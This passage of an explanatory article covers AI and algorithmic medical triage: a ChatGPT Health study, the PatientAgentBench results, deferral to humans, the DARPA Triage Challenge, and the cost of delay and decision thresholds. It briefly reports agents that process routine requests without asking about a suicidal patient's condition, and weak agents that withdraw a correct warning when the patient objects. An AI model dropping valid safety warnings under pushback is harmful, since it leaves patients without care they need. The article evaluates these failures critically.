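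The form of the question may also have contributed to the errors. The prompt in the paper's supplement told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask questions first. The scale had no option, such as same-day care, between going to the emergency department and seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Several of the wrong answers came with text saying that the patient was "unstable" or needed prompt treatment, which might have led a worried reader to seek care sooner than the letter suggested. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge the restriction but argue that real users leave out symptoms and misapply advice, so results outside the test are unlikely to be better. OpenAI responded that it welcomes independent research, according to The Gentle Light's *ChatGPT Health misses many medical emergencies, study finds*.

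ChatGPT Health's explanations suggest what went wrong in the asthma case. People having an asthma attack breathe fast, which normally lowers the carbon dioxide in their blood, so a raised level means that they are tiring and may soon stop breathing properly. ChatGPT Health called the man's raised level an early warning sign but discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences. A stroke is easier to recognise because the listed symptoms already show an emergency, whereas a patient with asthma can be getting dangerously worse while several findings still look normal.

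Normal test results may even have made ChatGPT Health less likely to send patients to hospital. When the message about ketoacidosis gave only symptoms, it sent the patient to hospital in all 16 versions. When the message included blood tests, it failed to do so in 5 of 16. The tests confirmed ketoacidosis but also showed normal potassium and kidney function, which the answers described as reassuring. These numbers are small, and across both emergencies the difference between messages with and without test results could easily be due to chance.

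A remark from friends or family that the symptoms were nothing serious also affected the advice, but only in cases where the doctors accepted either of two answers. In those cases, the share of answers that changed rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. Most of the changed answers were still acceptable, and only slightly more than half of the changes were towards less urgent care.

The agents in *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) have to find out what is wrong with the patient, whereas ChatGPT Health was given the facts and not allowed to ask for more. A language model plays a patient with a medical record and a personality, and the agent can book appointments, request prescriptions and queue the patient for a video call. The agent sees the record but not why the patient got in touch. The researchers, who work for Amazon, ran ten models from four developers through the same 1,200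 scenarios. Two of those models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, graded every conversation from 1 to 5, with 3 as a pass. The triage grade covers whether the agent asked enough questions, connected the symptoms and recommended the right level of care.

| Model | Passed on triage | Passed on clinical safety | Completed the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88% | 98% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86% | 98% | 100% |
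| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 91% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 91% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46% | 80% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 94% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32% | 79% | 99% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 32% | 56% | 93% |

Almost every agent did what the patient asked, and even weak ones escalated obvious emergencies. Agents failed mainly when the patient asked for something routine. For example, a patient who takes several drugs and has a record of suicidal thoughts and worsening symptoms may ask only to change pharmacy, and the agent makes the change without asking how the patient is. Agents also scored lower on triage with terse, stoic or sceptical patients, who volunteer less information. The weakest agents sometimes gave a correct warning and then withdrew it when the patient objected.

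Two of the models being tested also served as judges, which could have biased the grades, although the transcripts did not name the models. On a sample of 75 conversations, the judges' triage grades fell within one point of the clinicians' average 84% of the time, while clinicians came that close to each other only 70% of the time. One point is a lot on a five-point scale, so the order of the top few models means little, but the gap between 88% and 32% is too wide to attribute to the judges.

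An agent can misjudge an ambiguous emergency because it never obtains the fact that matters, or because it has that fact but gives more weight to reassuring ones. The first problem looks easier to fix. Vatanparvar and colleagues added rules for clinical screening and safety to the software around the model, without changing the model itself, and the pass rate rose to nearly 99% on every measure. This was a case study on their own benchmark, but it suggests that much of the weakness lay in when the agents asked questions.

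Later tests of other models found less undertriage than the ChatGPT Health test did, though on different cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers breathing problems, the area where ChatGPT Health did worst. ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy for six models, which recognised emergencies well but often confused routine appointments with care at home. Half of its 50 cases were emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50% without undertriaging anybody. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors, tends towards caution.

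In mental health crises, a fixed rule would probably work better than a model's judgement. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line when someone mentions suicidal thoughts. Ramaswamy and colleagues tried 14 such messages in 16 versions each, and the banner never appeared for ten of the messages. For one patient, it appeared every time the message gave only symptoms, but never when the message also included normal blood test results. In PatientAgentBench, leaving out the crisis line was the most common safety failure and accounted for almost all of the rare outright failures among the best models. Vatanparvar and colleagues recommend building the crisis line into the software so it does not depend on the model.

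### Leaving doubtful cases to people

Instead of forcing an answer every time, a hospital could let software decide only the cases it is likely to get right and send the rest to a person. This is easiest with a decision model, which gives a probability for each option on a fixed list and doesn't write free text. *GLiDE* (2026), a paper on one such model, sets out the usual method. The user picks a threshold, say 90%. If the model's top option has a probability of at least 90%, the system acts on it. If not, the case goes to someone else. Two numbers describe the result:

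- coverage = cases the system answers ÷ all cases
- selective risk = wrong answers ÷ cases the system answers

A higher confidence threshold usually reduces both the errors a model makes and the number of cases it answers. In *MedJev* (2026), a model that classifies medical images is right on 62% of 36,286 test cases. On the 14.4% of cases where it is most confident, it is right 93% of the time. A hospital that used only those answers would get about 5,200 images classified, with about 380 errors, and its doctors would still have to read the other 31,000. A model that is more accurate to begin with can set aside fewer cases. *Chinese Decision* (2026) tests three models on difficult decisions in medicine, law and other fields. Setting aside the least confident 20% of cases raised accuracy to between 92.5% and 94.7%, and setting aside half raised it above 99.3%.

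A 90% confidence threshold doesn't guarantee that 90% of the answers are right, because models can be overconfident. *Act or Defer* describes a method called StratCP, in which the user instead limits the share of wrong calls among the patients the system selects for action, say to 5%. The system selects as many patients as it can within that limit and defers on the rest. *Act or Defer* notes that good average accuracy isn't enough, because the errors may be concentrated among the selected patients.

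Methods of this kind set their thresholds on past cases with known answers, so they work only if new patients resemble the old ones. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tests decision models on 300 triage cases built from templates, with equal numbers in each class, and warns that hospitals would have to adjust the thresholds because the most urgent cases are rare in practice. As with overtriage at a disaster, a larger share of alarms are false when critical patients are rarer. If 90% of alarms are correct in a test set where half of the patients are critical, only about 16% would be correct in a waiting room where 2% of patients are critical.

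A system can also stay within its 5% limit on false alarms and still miss many critically ill people, leaving them in the deferred group to wait for a person like everyone else. For triage, a hospital would need a second limit, on the share of critical patients among those the system ranks as safe to wait.

Deferring uncertain answers to a human can save less work than the share of deferred answers suggests. In *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?* (2026), models answered 25 questions about each report. When a human reviewer checked the answers in which one model had less than 95% confidence, accuracy rose to 0.993 and the reviewer checked only 40% of the answers. But at any threshold from 80% up, at least 89% of reports contained an answer that needed checking. A triage assessment also combines many findings, so if any doubtful finding sends the patient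 to a nurse, the nurse would see nearly everyone.

Another approach is to add "I don't know" to the list of options and train the model to choose it. So far most decision models seem bad at this. In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026), most of the decision models recognised only 6% to 27% of the customer service requests that matched none of the available categories, while Gemini-3.8-Flash, an ordinary language model, recognised 85%. A triage model with the same flaw would pick the nearest familiar illness for a patient who can only say that something feels wrong.

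### The DARPA Triage Challenge

At a disaster scene there may be no nurse or anyone else to take the doubtful cases, which makes an uncertain answer more tempting. RoboScout won the DARPA Triage Challenge, as described earlier, but the challenge's first event is more useful for judging accuracy because one of the eleven teams published its results finding by finding. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that took Team Chiron to fourth place.

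The organisers laid out volunteers and medical mannequins as the casualties of an open battlefield, an ambushed convoy and a plane crash. Robots had up to thirty minutes to find the casualties and report on them, without touching them or getting human help. Each casualty was worth up to 12 points. Correct reports on severe bleeding and breathing trouble each earned 4 points in the first half of the run and 2 in the second. Reports on injuries to the head, torso, arms and legs earned 2 points in total if all four were right and 1 point if two or three were. Reports on eyes, speech and movement, which show how alert a casualty is, earned up to 2 points in the same way. Wrong answers and blanks both scored zero.

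These rules penalize delay heavily. Suppose a team is unsure whether a casualty is bleeding and could send the robot back for a second look after the halfway point. A correct answer would then be worth half as much, so the second look would have to double the chance of being right to make up for the delay. Even a coin toss is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, so the second look could at best break even. The rules do not penalize false alarms, so a team that wanted to win should have answered every question about every casualty, however little its robot had seen.

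Team Chiron's robot had a separate program for each sign, and these programs often returned nothing because a sensor failed or something blocked the view. The team therefore added a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. Three emergency-medicine experts supplied the links, and the engineers turned their words into numbers. If the experts said one thing almost always caused another, as losing a leg causes severe bleeding, the engineers gave the link a probability between 0.8 and 0.95. They gave moderate links 0.4 to 0.6. The network needed no training data, which is useful because hardly any exist for disasters.

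The network can then infer causes from effects. It gives a casualty with a head wound a 70% chance of having closed eyes. Suppose, with made-up figures for the rest, that 30% of casualties have a head wound and that 10% of the others have their eyes closed. Out of 100 casualties, 28 have closed eyes, and 21 of those have a head wound. If the camera reports closed eyes, the probability of a head wound therefore rises from 30% to 75%, though no program has examined the head. The network treats each camera report as certain because the programs gave no measure of confidence, so one wrong report can distort several other answers.

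Rusiecki and colleagues compared the robot's reports with and without the network for 20 casualties on the first two courses. They left out the plane crash because of a hardware failure. Each casualty had nine findings, making 180 possible answers.

| Finding | Correct answers, robot alone | Correct answers, with the network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe bleeding | 6 of 12 | 12 of 19 |
| Breathing trouble | 5 of 6 | 16 of 19 |
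| Head injury | 0 of 0 | 15 of 19 |
| Torso injury | 0 of 0 | 11 of 19 |
| Leg injury | 8 of 14 | 11 of 19 |
| Arm injury | 3 of 14 | 8 of 19 |
| Movement | 0 of 0 | 8 of 19 |
| Speech | 3 of 8 | 7 of 19 |
| Eyes | 0 of 1 | 8 of 19 |
| All findings | 25 of 55 | 96 of 171 |

The paper describes this as a rise in overall triage accuracy from 14% to 53%, counting every blank as an error. Among the answers the robot gave, accuracy rose only from 46% to 56%. If it had given 171 answers at its old accuracy, about 78 would have been correct. So roughly three-quarters of the improvement came from answering more often, and the rest from answering more accurately.

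Some of the network's new answers may also depend little on the individual casualty. No program had reported on anyone's head, yet the network assessed the head correctly in 15 of 19 casualties. If most of them had no head injury, a robot that always reported "normal" would have done about as well. Comparing the network with that fixed answer would show how much its medical knowledge contributed, but Rusiecki and colleagues compare the network only with the robot alone.

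### When a guess is better than silence

The network added 71 correct findings and 45 wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong finding does. If each correct finding earns one point and each wrong one loses one point, the robot alone scores −5 and the robot with the network scores 21. If a wrong finding loses three points, the scores are −65 and −129, so the robot alone, which reported fewer findings, does better. The two are equal when a wrong finding does about 1.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good. DARPA's rules for the first event did not penalize wrong findings, so Team Chiron's strategy made sense in the competition, though it might not at a real disaster.

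As with overtriage and undertriage, the harm depends on which way the error goes. A false report of severe bleeding wastes a medic's trip, while a false all-clear can lead to a death. When the network leaves the answer blank, medics at least know that the casualty still needs checking. Seven of the network's 19 answers about bleeding were wrong, and the published counts do not separate the two kinds of error. A robot could reasonably report probable bleeding on fairly weak evidence and rule it out only on strong evidence.

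The system could also answer some questions and leave others blank, as a decision model does when it defers on doubtful cases. With the network, 31 of 38 answers about breathing and head injuries were correct, compared with 31 of 76 about arms, movement, speech and eyes. The more accurate categories are easy to pick out once the results are known, and 20 casualties are too few to establish a rule for which questions to answer. But a medic would probably be better off with only the first group of answers, or with a probability next to each answer to show which ones are guesses.

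Leaving an assessment blank helps only if someone comes to complete it. The City Room had only one paramedic for 22 minutes, so even a rough guess about who was bleeding badly could have been useful.

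## What delay costs and how to calculate it

A rough answer now can be worth more than a good one in ten minutes, but only if the delay would cause harm. Someone in cardiac arrest loses a measurable part of their chance of survival every minute, while someone with a broken wrist loses almost nothing in an hour. Researchers have measured this loss for a few conditions, and such figures can be put into formulas to decide who is treated first.

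### How much harm delay does

The clearest evidence comes from cardiac arrest. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart quivers instead of pumping, and an electric shock can stop the quivering. Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, studied 3,723 people in the Netherlands whose collapse someone witnessed. The first shock stopped the fibrillation in 93% of patients who got it within six minutes of the emergency call, but in only 75% of those who waited more than 16 minutes. The chance of leaving hospital alive was 6% lower with each extra minute. Each 6% is taken from the chance that remained a minute earlier, so ten extra minutes would cut the chance by nearly half.

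Sepsis, a damaging reaction to infection, kills more slowly. In septic shock, its most severe form, blood pressure stays dangerously low. Among 2,154 septic shock patients in Canada and the United States who first received an effective antibiotic after their blood pressure dropped, 79.9% of those treated within an hour of the drop survived. Over the next six hours, survival fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points for each hour of delay.

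A larger study, *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (Seymour, Gesten and colleagues, 2017), found a much smaller effect in 49,331 patients at 149 hospitals in New York State. The odds of death (the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving) rose by 4% for each hour patients waited for antibiotics, compared with 12% in the septic shock patients. Since 22.8% of the New York patients died, 4% higher odds means about 0.7 more deaths per 100 patients.

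The two figures are compatible because fewer than half of the New York patients were in shock, and the effect there also appeared stronger in patients who needed drugs to keep their blood pressure up. One study also measured delay from when blood pressure fell, and the other from when staff began the hospital's sepsis protocol. The harm from an hour of delay therefore varies even within one disease, and software that used the septic shock figure for everyone with an infection would greatly exaggerate the urgency of most cases.

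Long waits for a hospital bed are also associated with more deaths. Among 5.2 million people admitted through England's major emergency departments between April 2016 and March 2018, deaths within 30 days rose steadily with time spent in the department beyond five hours. There was about one extra death for every 82 patients who waited beyond six to eight hours. These figures are adjusted for age, other illnesses and crowding.

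Ambulance services often judge themselves by response time, but *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that studies of emergencies other than cardiac arrest often find no statistically significant link between response time and survival. A real effect in a small group of patients could easily disappear in an average over everyone who calls an ambulance.

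### Why sicker patients distort the figures

Nearly all of this evidence is observational, and staff try to treat the sickest patients first. Because those patients are also the most likely to die, fast treatment can look harmful. In *Intensive care unit admission from the emergency department*, patients who reached intensive care in under four hours died more often than those who took longer, but the gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the groups. Seymour and colleagues found no benefit from giving intravenous fluids sooner, but warn against abandoning early fluids because doctors give them fastest to the patients who look worst.

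Adjusting for severity works only if some patients treated late were as sick as those treated early. *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock* notes that the sickest patients almost always get antibiotics at once, so many of them have no late-treated counterpart. Patients who die while waiting are also left out of the late group, which makes waiting look safer. *Timing of Antibiotics in ICU Pneumonia*, which found higher mortality with early antibiotics, says it could not fully correct for this bias.

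The bias can also make waiting look more harmful than it is. Very sick patients may spend longer in an emergency department because staff need more time to stabilise them, which would raise the death rate among long stays even if waiting did no harm. The English records contain no pulse or blood pressure readings, so we can't tell from them how much of the increase comes from this. For the New York data, Seymour and colleagues calculated that a hidden difference could fully explain their main result only if it were at least twice as common among patients treated an hour later and also raised the odds of death by more than 35%. Hidden differences are therefore less likely to explain the whole result, but a smaller bias could still have changed the size of the effect.

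Road closures provide a better test because they delay patients regardless of how sick they are. Researchers compared older Americans taken to hospital with a heart attack or cardiac arrest on the day of a major marathon with similar patients in the weeks before and after. *Delays in Emergency Care Up Mortality During Major Marathons* (HealthDay, 2017) reports that 28.2% of the race-day patients died within a month, against 24.9% of the others. Ambulance journeys took 4.4 minutes longer (Medical Xpress, 2017). That is a short delay for three extra deaths per 100 patients, but nearly a quarter of the patients travelled without an ambulance, and the researchers suspect that many of those journeys were slow too. Nobody recorded how long they took, so the study can't show how much each minute of delay raises mortality.

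### Three shapes of loss

An average loss per hour is a poor guide if most of the harm comes at one moment. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, and Adam Seiver, a critical-care specialist at Stanford, designed an experimental program to help paramedics without trauma expertise decide whom to move first. Their paper *Time-Critical Action* (1997) describes three common ways delay causes losses.

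- *Urgency*: the loss grows throughout the wait, as in cardiac arrest. It need not grow at a constant rate.
- *Deadline*: waiting costs little or nothing until a certain moment, and then a lot. A spacecraft that misses its opportunity to re-enter the atmosphere is an example.
- *Uncertain deadline*: there is such a moment, but nobody knows when it will come.

Internal bleeding can give treatment an uncertain deadline. The body may keep blood pressure up for a while by narrowing blood vessels and speeding up the heart, and then fail quickly. If a patient is equally likely to collapse at any moment in the next hour, a 15-minute wait has a 25% chance of being too long, and a 30-minute wait has a 50% chance. The risk rises steadily even though the patient may look stable, so a paramedic who waits for visible deterioration has already accepted most of the risk.

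### The expected cost of delayed action

Horvitz and Seiver combine the shape of the loss with uncertainty about the diagnosis. The *expected cost of delayed action* (ECDA) is the expected value of the best action now minus that of the best action after a given wait:

ECDA = max_A Σ_j p(H_j | E) · u(A, H_j, t₀) − max_A Σ_j p(H_j | E) · u(A, H_j, t)

Here H_j is one of the conditions the patient might have, and p(H_j | E) is its probability given the evidence E. The term u(A, H_j, t) is the value of taking action A at time t if the patient has that condition. For each action, the formula multiplies value by probability and adds the results over all conditions, and "max" picks the action with the highest total. The first half does this for the present, t₀, and the second for the later time, t.

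One of the paper's examples is an unconscious motorcyclist. The program's most likely diagnosis is a severe, permanent brain injury, for which fast treatment usually makes little difference. But it also assigns a probability of 0.1 to a bleed inside the skull, for which speed matters a great deal. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a patient with such a bleed has a 0.70 chance of survival if moved now and 0.30 if moved in an hour, and that delay makes no difference if he has no bleed. Waiting an hour then lowers the motorcyclist's overall chance of survival by 0.1 × 0.40, or 0.04. If another patient definitely has an injury that lowers survival from 0.99 to 0.97 over the same hour, a drop of 0.02, the motorcyclist should go first.

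The most likely diagnosis contributes nothing to this result, so a program that reported only that diagnosis would leave out the reason for hurrying, however accurate its diagnoses were.

The formula is harder to apply when the time of injury is unknown. If the chance of survival holds steady for 30 minutes and then drops sharply, a further 20-minute delay doesn't reduce it for someone injured five minutes ago but greatly reduces it for someone injured 25 minutes ago. Horvitz and Seiver deal with this by averaging over the possible times of injury.

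The formula also assumes that whoever acts later will choose the best action. A second measure, the expected cost of delay and misdiagnosis, allows for mistakes by averaging over the actions people are likely to take. Allowing for later mistakes can only raise the cost, so under the paper's own formulas the ordinary ECDA is a lower bound on the cost of delay, although the paper calls it an upper bound. Neither measure includes the value of what someone might learn while waiting, which matters for deciding how long to deliberate.

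Horvitz had already used the idea at NASA, where flight engineers monitored the Space Shuttle's thrusters on crowded screens. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 1995) describes a system called Vista that could rank possible faults by the expected cost of delay in reviewing them. An improbable fault that could soon destroy an engine might appear above a probable sensor fault. The ranking directed the engineers' attention, but they still made the decisions.

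### What happens during the wait

The harm caused by delay depends on the default state, which is what continues until someone acts. When the Shuttle's engineers waited during a burn, the engine kept firing, and a fault in the fuel supply could destroy it. But stopping the engine too early could force the Shuttle down into the ocean. If the same fault occurred with the engine off, delay would have different consequences.

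Cardiac arrest shows how much the default state can matter. *Time boundaries of the three-phase time-sensitive model for ventricular fibrillation cardiac arrest* (Goto, Funada and colleagues, 2021) compared Japanese patients who had received chest compressions from a bystander with patients who had not. Among those who got their first shock 17 minutes after collapsing, 17.1% of patients who had received compressions were alive a month later without serious brain damage, compared with 7.3% of those who had not. The compressions had kept some blood moving during the delay. The gap remained after adjusting for age and other differences. There was no significant difference when the first shock came within seven minutes or after more than 17.

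First aid can therefore buy time, but it also takes time. Horvitz and Seiver treat it as subtracting some minutes from the duration of the injury and adding the minutes needed to give it:

effective delay = time to hospital − time bought + time spent on first aid

Suppose the hospital is 30 minutes away (the figures here are made up). A tourniquet that takes one minute to apply and makes up for 20 minutes of bleeding reduces the effective delay to 11 minutes. Spending ten minutes setting up a drip that makes up for only five increases it to 35. The time gained also depends on the injury, so a tourniquet on the leg doesn't help a patient who is actually bleeding into the abdomen. A paramedic who is unsure where the bleeding is can use the formula to weigh both possibilities.

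This calculation covers one patient. When others are waiting, every minute of first aid delays their care by a minute, so the time it gains for the first patient must also make up for the harm to them. This is why it makes sense for SALT to allow only quick treatments, and for the first paramedic at a major incident to follow the rule of not stopping to treat anyone.

### One ambulance and two patients

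Suppose one ambulance can carry one patient at a time and needs 30 minutes per trip. Patient A has a 0.80 chance of survival if taken now and 0.50 if taken second. Patient B, who is sicker, has chances of 0.30 and 0.25.

| Order | A's chance | B's chance | Expected survivors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A first | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| B first | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Taking B, the sicker patient, first loses an average of 0.25 lives per incident, or 25 per 100 such incidents, because waiting lowers A's chance of survival by 0.30 and B's by only 0.05. A's better chance of survival does not by itself justify taking A first. If A's injury were stable and waiting lowered A's chance only from 0.80 to 0.78, taking B first would give 1.08 expected survivors and taking A first would give 1.05. Both results assume that the aim is to maximise survivors, which some ethicists dispute.

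START has no step for this comparison. It would send B first if B had a red tag and A a yellow one, however few ambulances there were. *Resource-Based Patient Prioritization in Mass-Casualty Incidents* criticises START for ignoring limited resources and changes in survival chances over time. A proposed replacement, *ReSTART* (2014), gives more priority to yellow patients as ambulances become scarcer. Red patients can go first when there are plenty of ambulances, because yellow patients wait only briefly and lose little, but with very few ambulances the yellow patients would wait so long that they would lose their initially good chances of survival. In 9,000 simulated incidents, ReSTART's order led to significantly fewer deaths than START's, although the simulations are only as realistic as the survival figures put into them.

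### The queueing rule

The ambulance example is simple because both trips take the same time. Suppose instead that a surgeon has two patients. The first loses one percentage point in chance of survival per minute of waiting and needs a 60-minute operation. The second loses half a point per minute and needs a ten-minute operation. The second patient should go first, despite deteriorating more slowly, because the first would then lose 10 points while waiting, whereas the second would lose 30 points waiting for the first.

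In general, the surgeon should divide the cost of each minute a patient waits by that patient's treatment time, and start with the patient for whom the result is highest. Queueing theorists call this the cμ rule, where c is the cost of each minute of waiting and μ is the service rate, or one divided by the average treatment time. Similar reasoning supports the First World War manual's advice to put a dozen shorter cases ahead of one long one.

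Li, Gurushankar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule*, set out the conditions under which the rule gives the lowest average cost:

- There is one server, who can interrupt a case for a more important one.
- Cases arrive at random, at a steady average rate.
- The time already spent on a case gives no clue to how much longer it will take.
- Each minute of waiting costs the same for a given type of case.

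Most of these conditions don't hold in hospitals. A surgeon can't safely leave one patient halfway through an operation, and the harm from waiting rarely grows at a constant rate. A generalised version of the rule uses the current harm per minute of waiting, but this works badly with deadlines. If a patient is safe for an hour and then deteriorates fast, the harm per minute is zero until the hour is up, so the rule gives them priority only after it is too late.

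Li and colleagues correct this by using the expected cost at a later time, which they set further ahead when the system is busier. If cases of one type take ten minutes on average and three arrive each hour, the average time ahead is 20 minutes. If five arrive each hour, it is an hour. In their simulations, this did better than the existing rules. But they assume that the cost per minute never falls as the wait gets longer. In medicine it eventually does, because further delay doesn't affect survival once a patient is beyond saving.

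In a disaster, many patients need help at once, and staff usually finish one treatment before starting another. Master, Chan and Bambos (2016), in *Myopic Policies for Non-Preemptive Scheduling of Jobs with Decaying Value*, show that finding the best order in such cases is computationally intractable in general. They therefore tested three simpler rules: treat whoever would gain the most from immediate treatment, whoever would gain the most per minute of treatment, or whoever is closest to the deadline after which treatment is useless. The gain-per-minute rule gave the most reliable results, especially with many different kinds of patients. The deadline rule sometimes did best, but small changes in the situation could make it perform badly.

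Even the most reliable of these rules is based only on the patient about to be treated and leaves out what the others lose by waiting. In the ambulance example with a stable A, it would wrongly put A first. *Development of an Anticipatory Triage-Ranking Algorithm Using Dynamic Simulation* proposes ranking casualties by how long they would survive without treatment, which is close to the nearest-deadline rule. This ranking can identify a severely injured casualty whom START would tag green for being able to walk. But a short survival time doesn't mean treatment would help, and the paper says that treating the worst cases first gives poor results when resources are scarce.

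All of these methods require an estimate of how survival falls with time, which researchers cannot ethically measure by leaving injured people untreated. Horvitz and Seiver asked trauma experts for their estimates. The anticipatory ranking assumes a general shape for the decline and was tested on 82,277 artificial patients. Calculating a treatment order to several decimal places does not make such figures more reliable. Rough figures may still be good enough when patients differ widely. In the original ambulance example, A's loss from waiting is six times B's, so taking A first would be a mistake only if the estimate for A were more than six times too high.

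## When to stop gathering information and act

Waiting uses up time to act, but it can also bring useful information. A doctor who waits ten minutes may get a test result, and a program that calculates for ten more seconds may get a better estimate. Waiting is worthwhile only if the information could change the decision and acting on it will still do enough good by the time it arrives.

### The decision threshold

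Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient who may or may not be ill, and no more tests are available. The *decision threshold* is the probability of illness above which treating is better than not treating. It depends on B, the benefit of treating someone who is ill, and H, the harm of treating someone who is well. If the probability of illness is p, treatment has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. The threshold p* is the probability at which the two are equal:

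p* = H ÷ (H + B)

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives the formula, which dates from 1975. Suppose, with made-up figures, that treatment raises an ill patient's chance of survival by 0.40 and lowers a well patient's by 0.02. The threshold is then 0.02 ÷ (0.40 + 0.02), or about 0.05. The doctor should therefore treat a patient who has a 10% chance of being ill, even though nine out of ten such patients don't need treatment.

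With these figures, leaving one ill person untreated does as much harm as treating 20 well people. Trauma systems accept overtriage for this kind of reason. When the hospital is full, an unnecessary treatment also takes a bed from someone else. If that raises the harm of unnecessary treatment from 0.02 to 0.10, the threshold for treating rises to 0.20.

Thresholds therefore differ greatly between treatments. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain that a patient has lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

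The formula gives a wrong answer if p and B both count the same risk. For example, a patient who has had a blood clot may take a drug that prevents further clots but can cause bleeding. If the doctor defines the disease as having another clot, the risk of that clot counts in both p and B. Djulbegovic and colleagues avoid this by treating the tendency to form clots as certain and setting a threshold for the risk of another clot. The threshold is the harm of the drug divided by the share of clots it prevents. If the drug prevents 80% of clots and causes an equally serious bleed in 2% of patients, the threshold is 2.5%. A hospital could make the same mistake when choosing a cut-off for triage software that estimates the probability of death or intensive care, because that software also predicts an outcome rather than a disease.

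Patients' preferences matter too. Someone who considers a bleed twice as bad as a clot should have roughly twice the threshold.

### How the threshold changes with time

Delay usually makes treatment less effective. If the benefit falls from 0.40 to 0.10 while the harm stays at 0.02, the threshold probability of illness that justifies treatment rises from about 0.05 to about 0.17. A patient with a 10% chance of being ill was above the threshold at first and is now below it. The patient is no less likely to be ill, but treatment would now do too little good to justify the harm.

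The threshold can also fall. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that withholding treatment does more harm when the patient is severely ill, so the threshold changes as the patient improves or deteriorates. If a patient gets worse but treatment still works, the benefit of treating is larger. A rise in the benefit from 0.40 to 0.60 lowers the threshold to about 0.03. If a hospital never updates its cut-off, its software will miss changes in both directions.

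### When a test is worth the wait

For the patient with a 10% chance of being ill, treating at once gives an expected gain in survival of 0.10 × 0.40 − 0.90 × 0.02, or 0.022. With a perfect test, the doctor would treat only if the patient were ill, so the expected gain from waiting would be 0.10 × B, where B is the benefit of treatment that remains when the result arrives. Waiting is better only while B is above 0.22. If the benefit falls from 0.40 by 0.01 a minute, the result has to arrive within 18 minutes.

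A less reliable test has to be faster. If it detects 90% of ill people and wrongly flags 10% of well people, B has to stay above about 0.26, so the test must take less than 14 minutes.

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, turned this comparison into a rule with two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment without testing below the lower threshold and treats without testing above the higher one. Testing makes sense only between them, where the result could change the decision. The table shows the thresholds for the same made-up treatment, with a perfectly accurate test that itself lowers survival by 0.001.

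| Benefit left when the result arrives | Withhold treatment | Test first | Treat at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | p below 0.003 | 0.003 to 0.16 | p above 0.16 |
| 0.20 | p below 0.005 | 0.005 to 0.09 | p above 0.09 |
| 0.10 | p below 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.06 | p above 0.06 |

A slower test is worth doing for fewer patients, mainly because those with a moderate chance of being ill should be treated straight away instead.

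### Protos and the value of more computation

A program can face the choice between acting now and thinking longer even when it has all the information it will get, because interpreting that information also takes time. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 1991) describes Protos, an experimental program that decided how long to keep calculating before recommending a treatment.

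Protos used a Bayesian network to estimate the probability that a patient had a certain condition. An exact answer could take a long time, so the program calculated an upper and a lower bound and gradually narrowed the gap between them. If it had to act at once, it used the midpoint. It also stored the rate at which each treatment lost value with delay. Horvitz and Rutledge got these rates by asking an expert what risk of instant death a patient should accept in exchange for an immediate cure, and how that risk would grow if the alternative were treatment after longer delays.

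After each step, Protos estimated the *value of computation*, which is the expected value of calculating for one more step and then acting, minus the expected value of acting now. The estimate included the loss from the delay. If this value was positive, Protos calculated for another step. Otherwise, it made its recommendation. Once both bounds are on the same side of the decision threshold, more calculation can't change the decision, so it has no value.

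In one test, the patient had either a severe breathing problem that required risky ventilation or a minor reaction that would probably pass. Protos stopped after 20 seconds, when another step was no longer worth the delay, and advised against ventilation. A complete calculation later led to the same advice. When Horvitz and Rutledge reduced the loss from each second of delay, Protos continued for 40 seconds, until the upper bound fell below the threshold and further calculation could not change the advice.

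Another test involved a patient with very low blood pressure and a racing heart. The cause was either heart failure, which requires removing fluid, or a shortage of fluid, which requires adding it. The wrong treatment could kill the patient. Protos took 115 seconds to reach a recommendation. When the researchers lowered the patient's blood pressure further, Protos modeled the value of treating heart failure as falling eight times as fast, and it gave the same recommendation after 30 seconds. At that rate, the treatment would lose about 21% of its value in 30 seconds and 60% in 115 seconds.

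Protos looked only one step ahead, so it could stop calculating too soon. If a calculation gives no useful result in its first two steps but determines the best action in the third, a program that evaluates only the next step will find a delay with no benefit and act at once. Horvitz and Rutledge found cases where the value of computation fell to zero or below and later became positive again.

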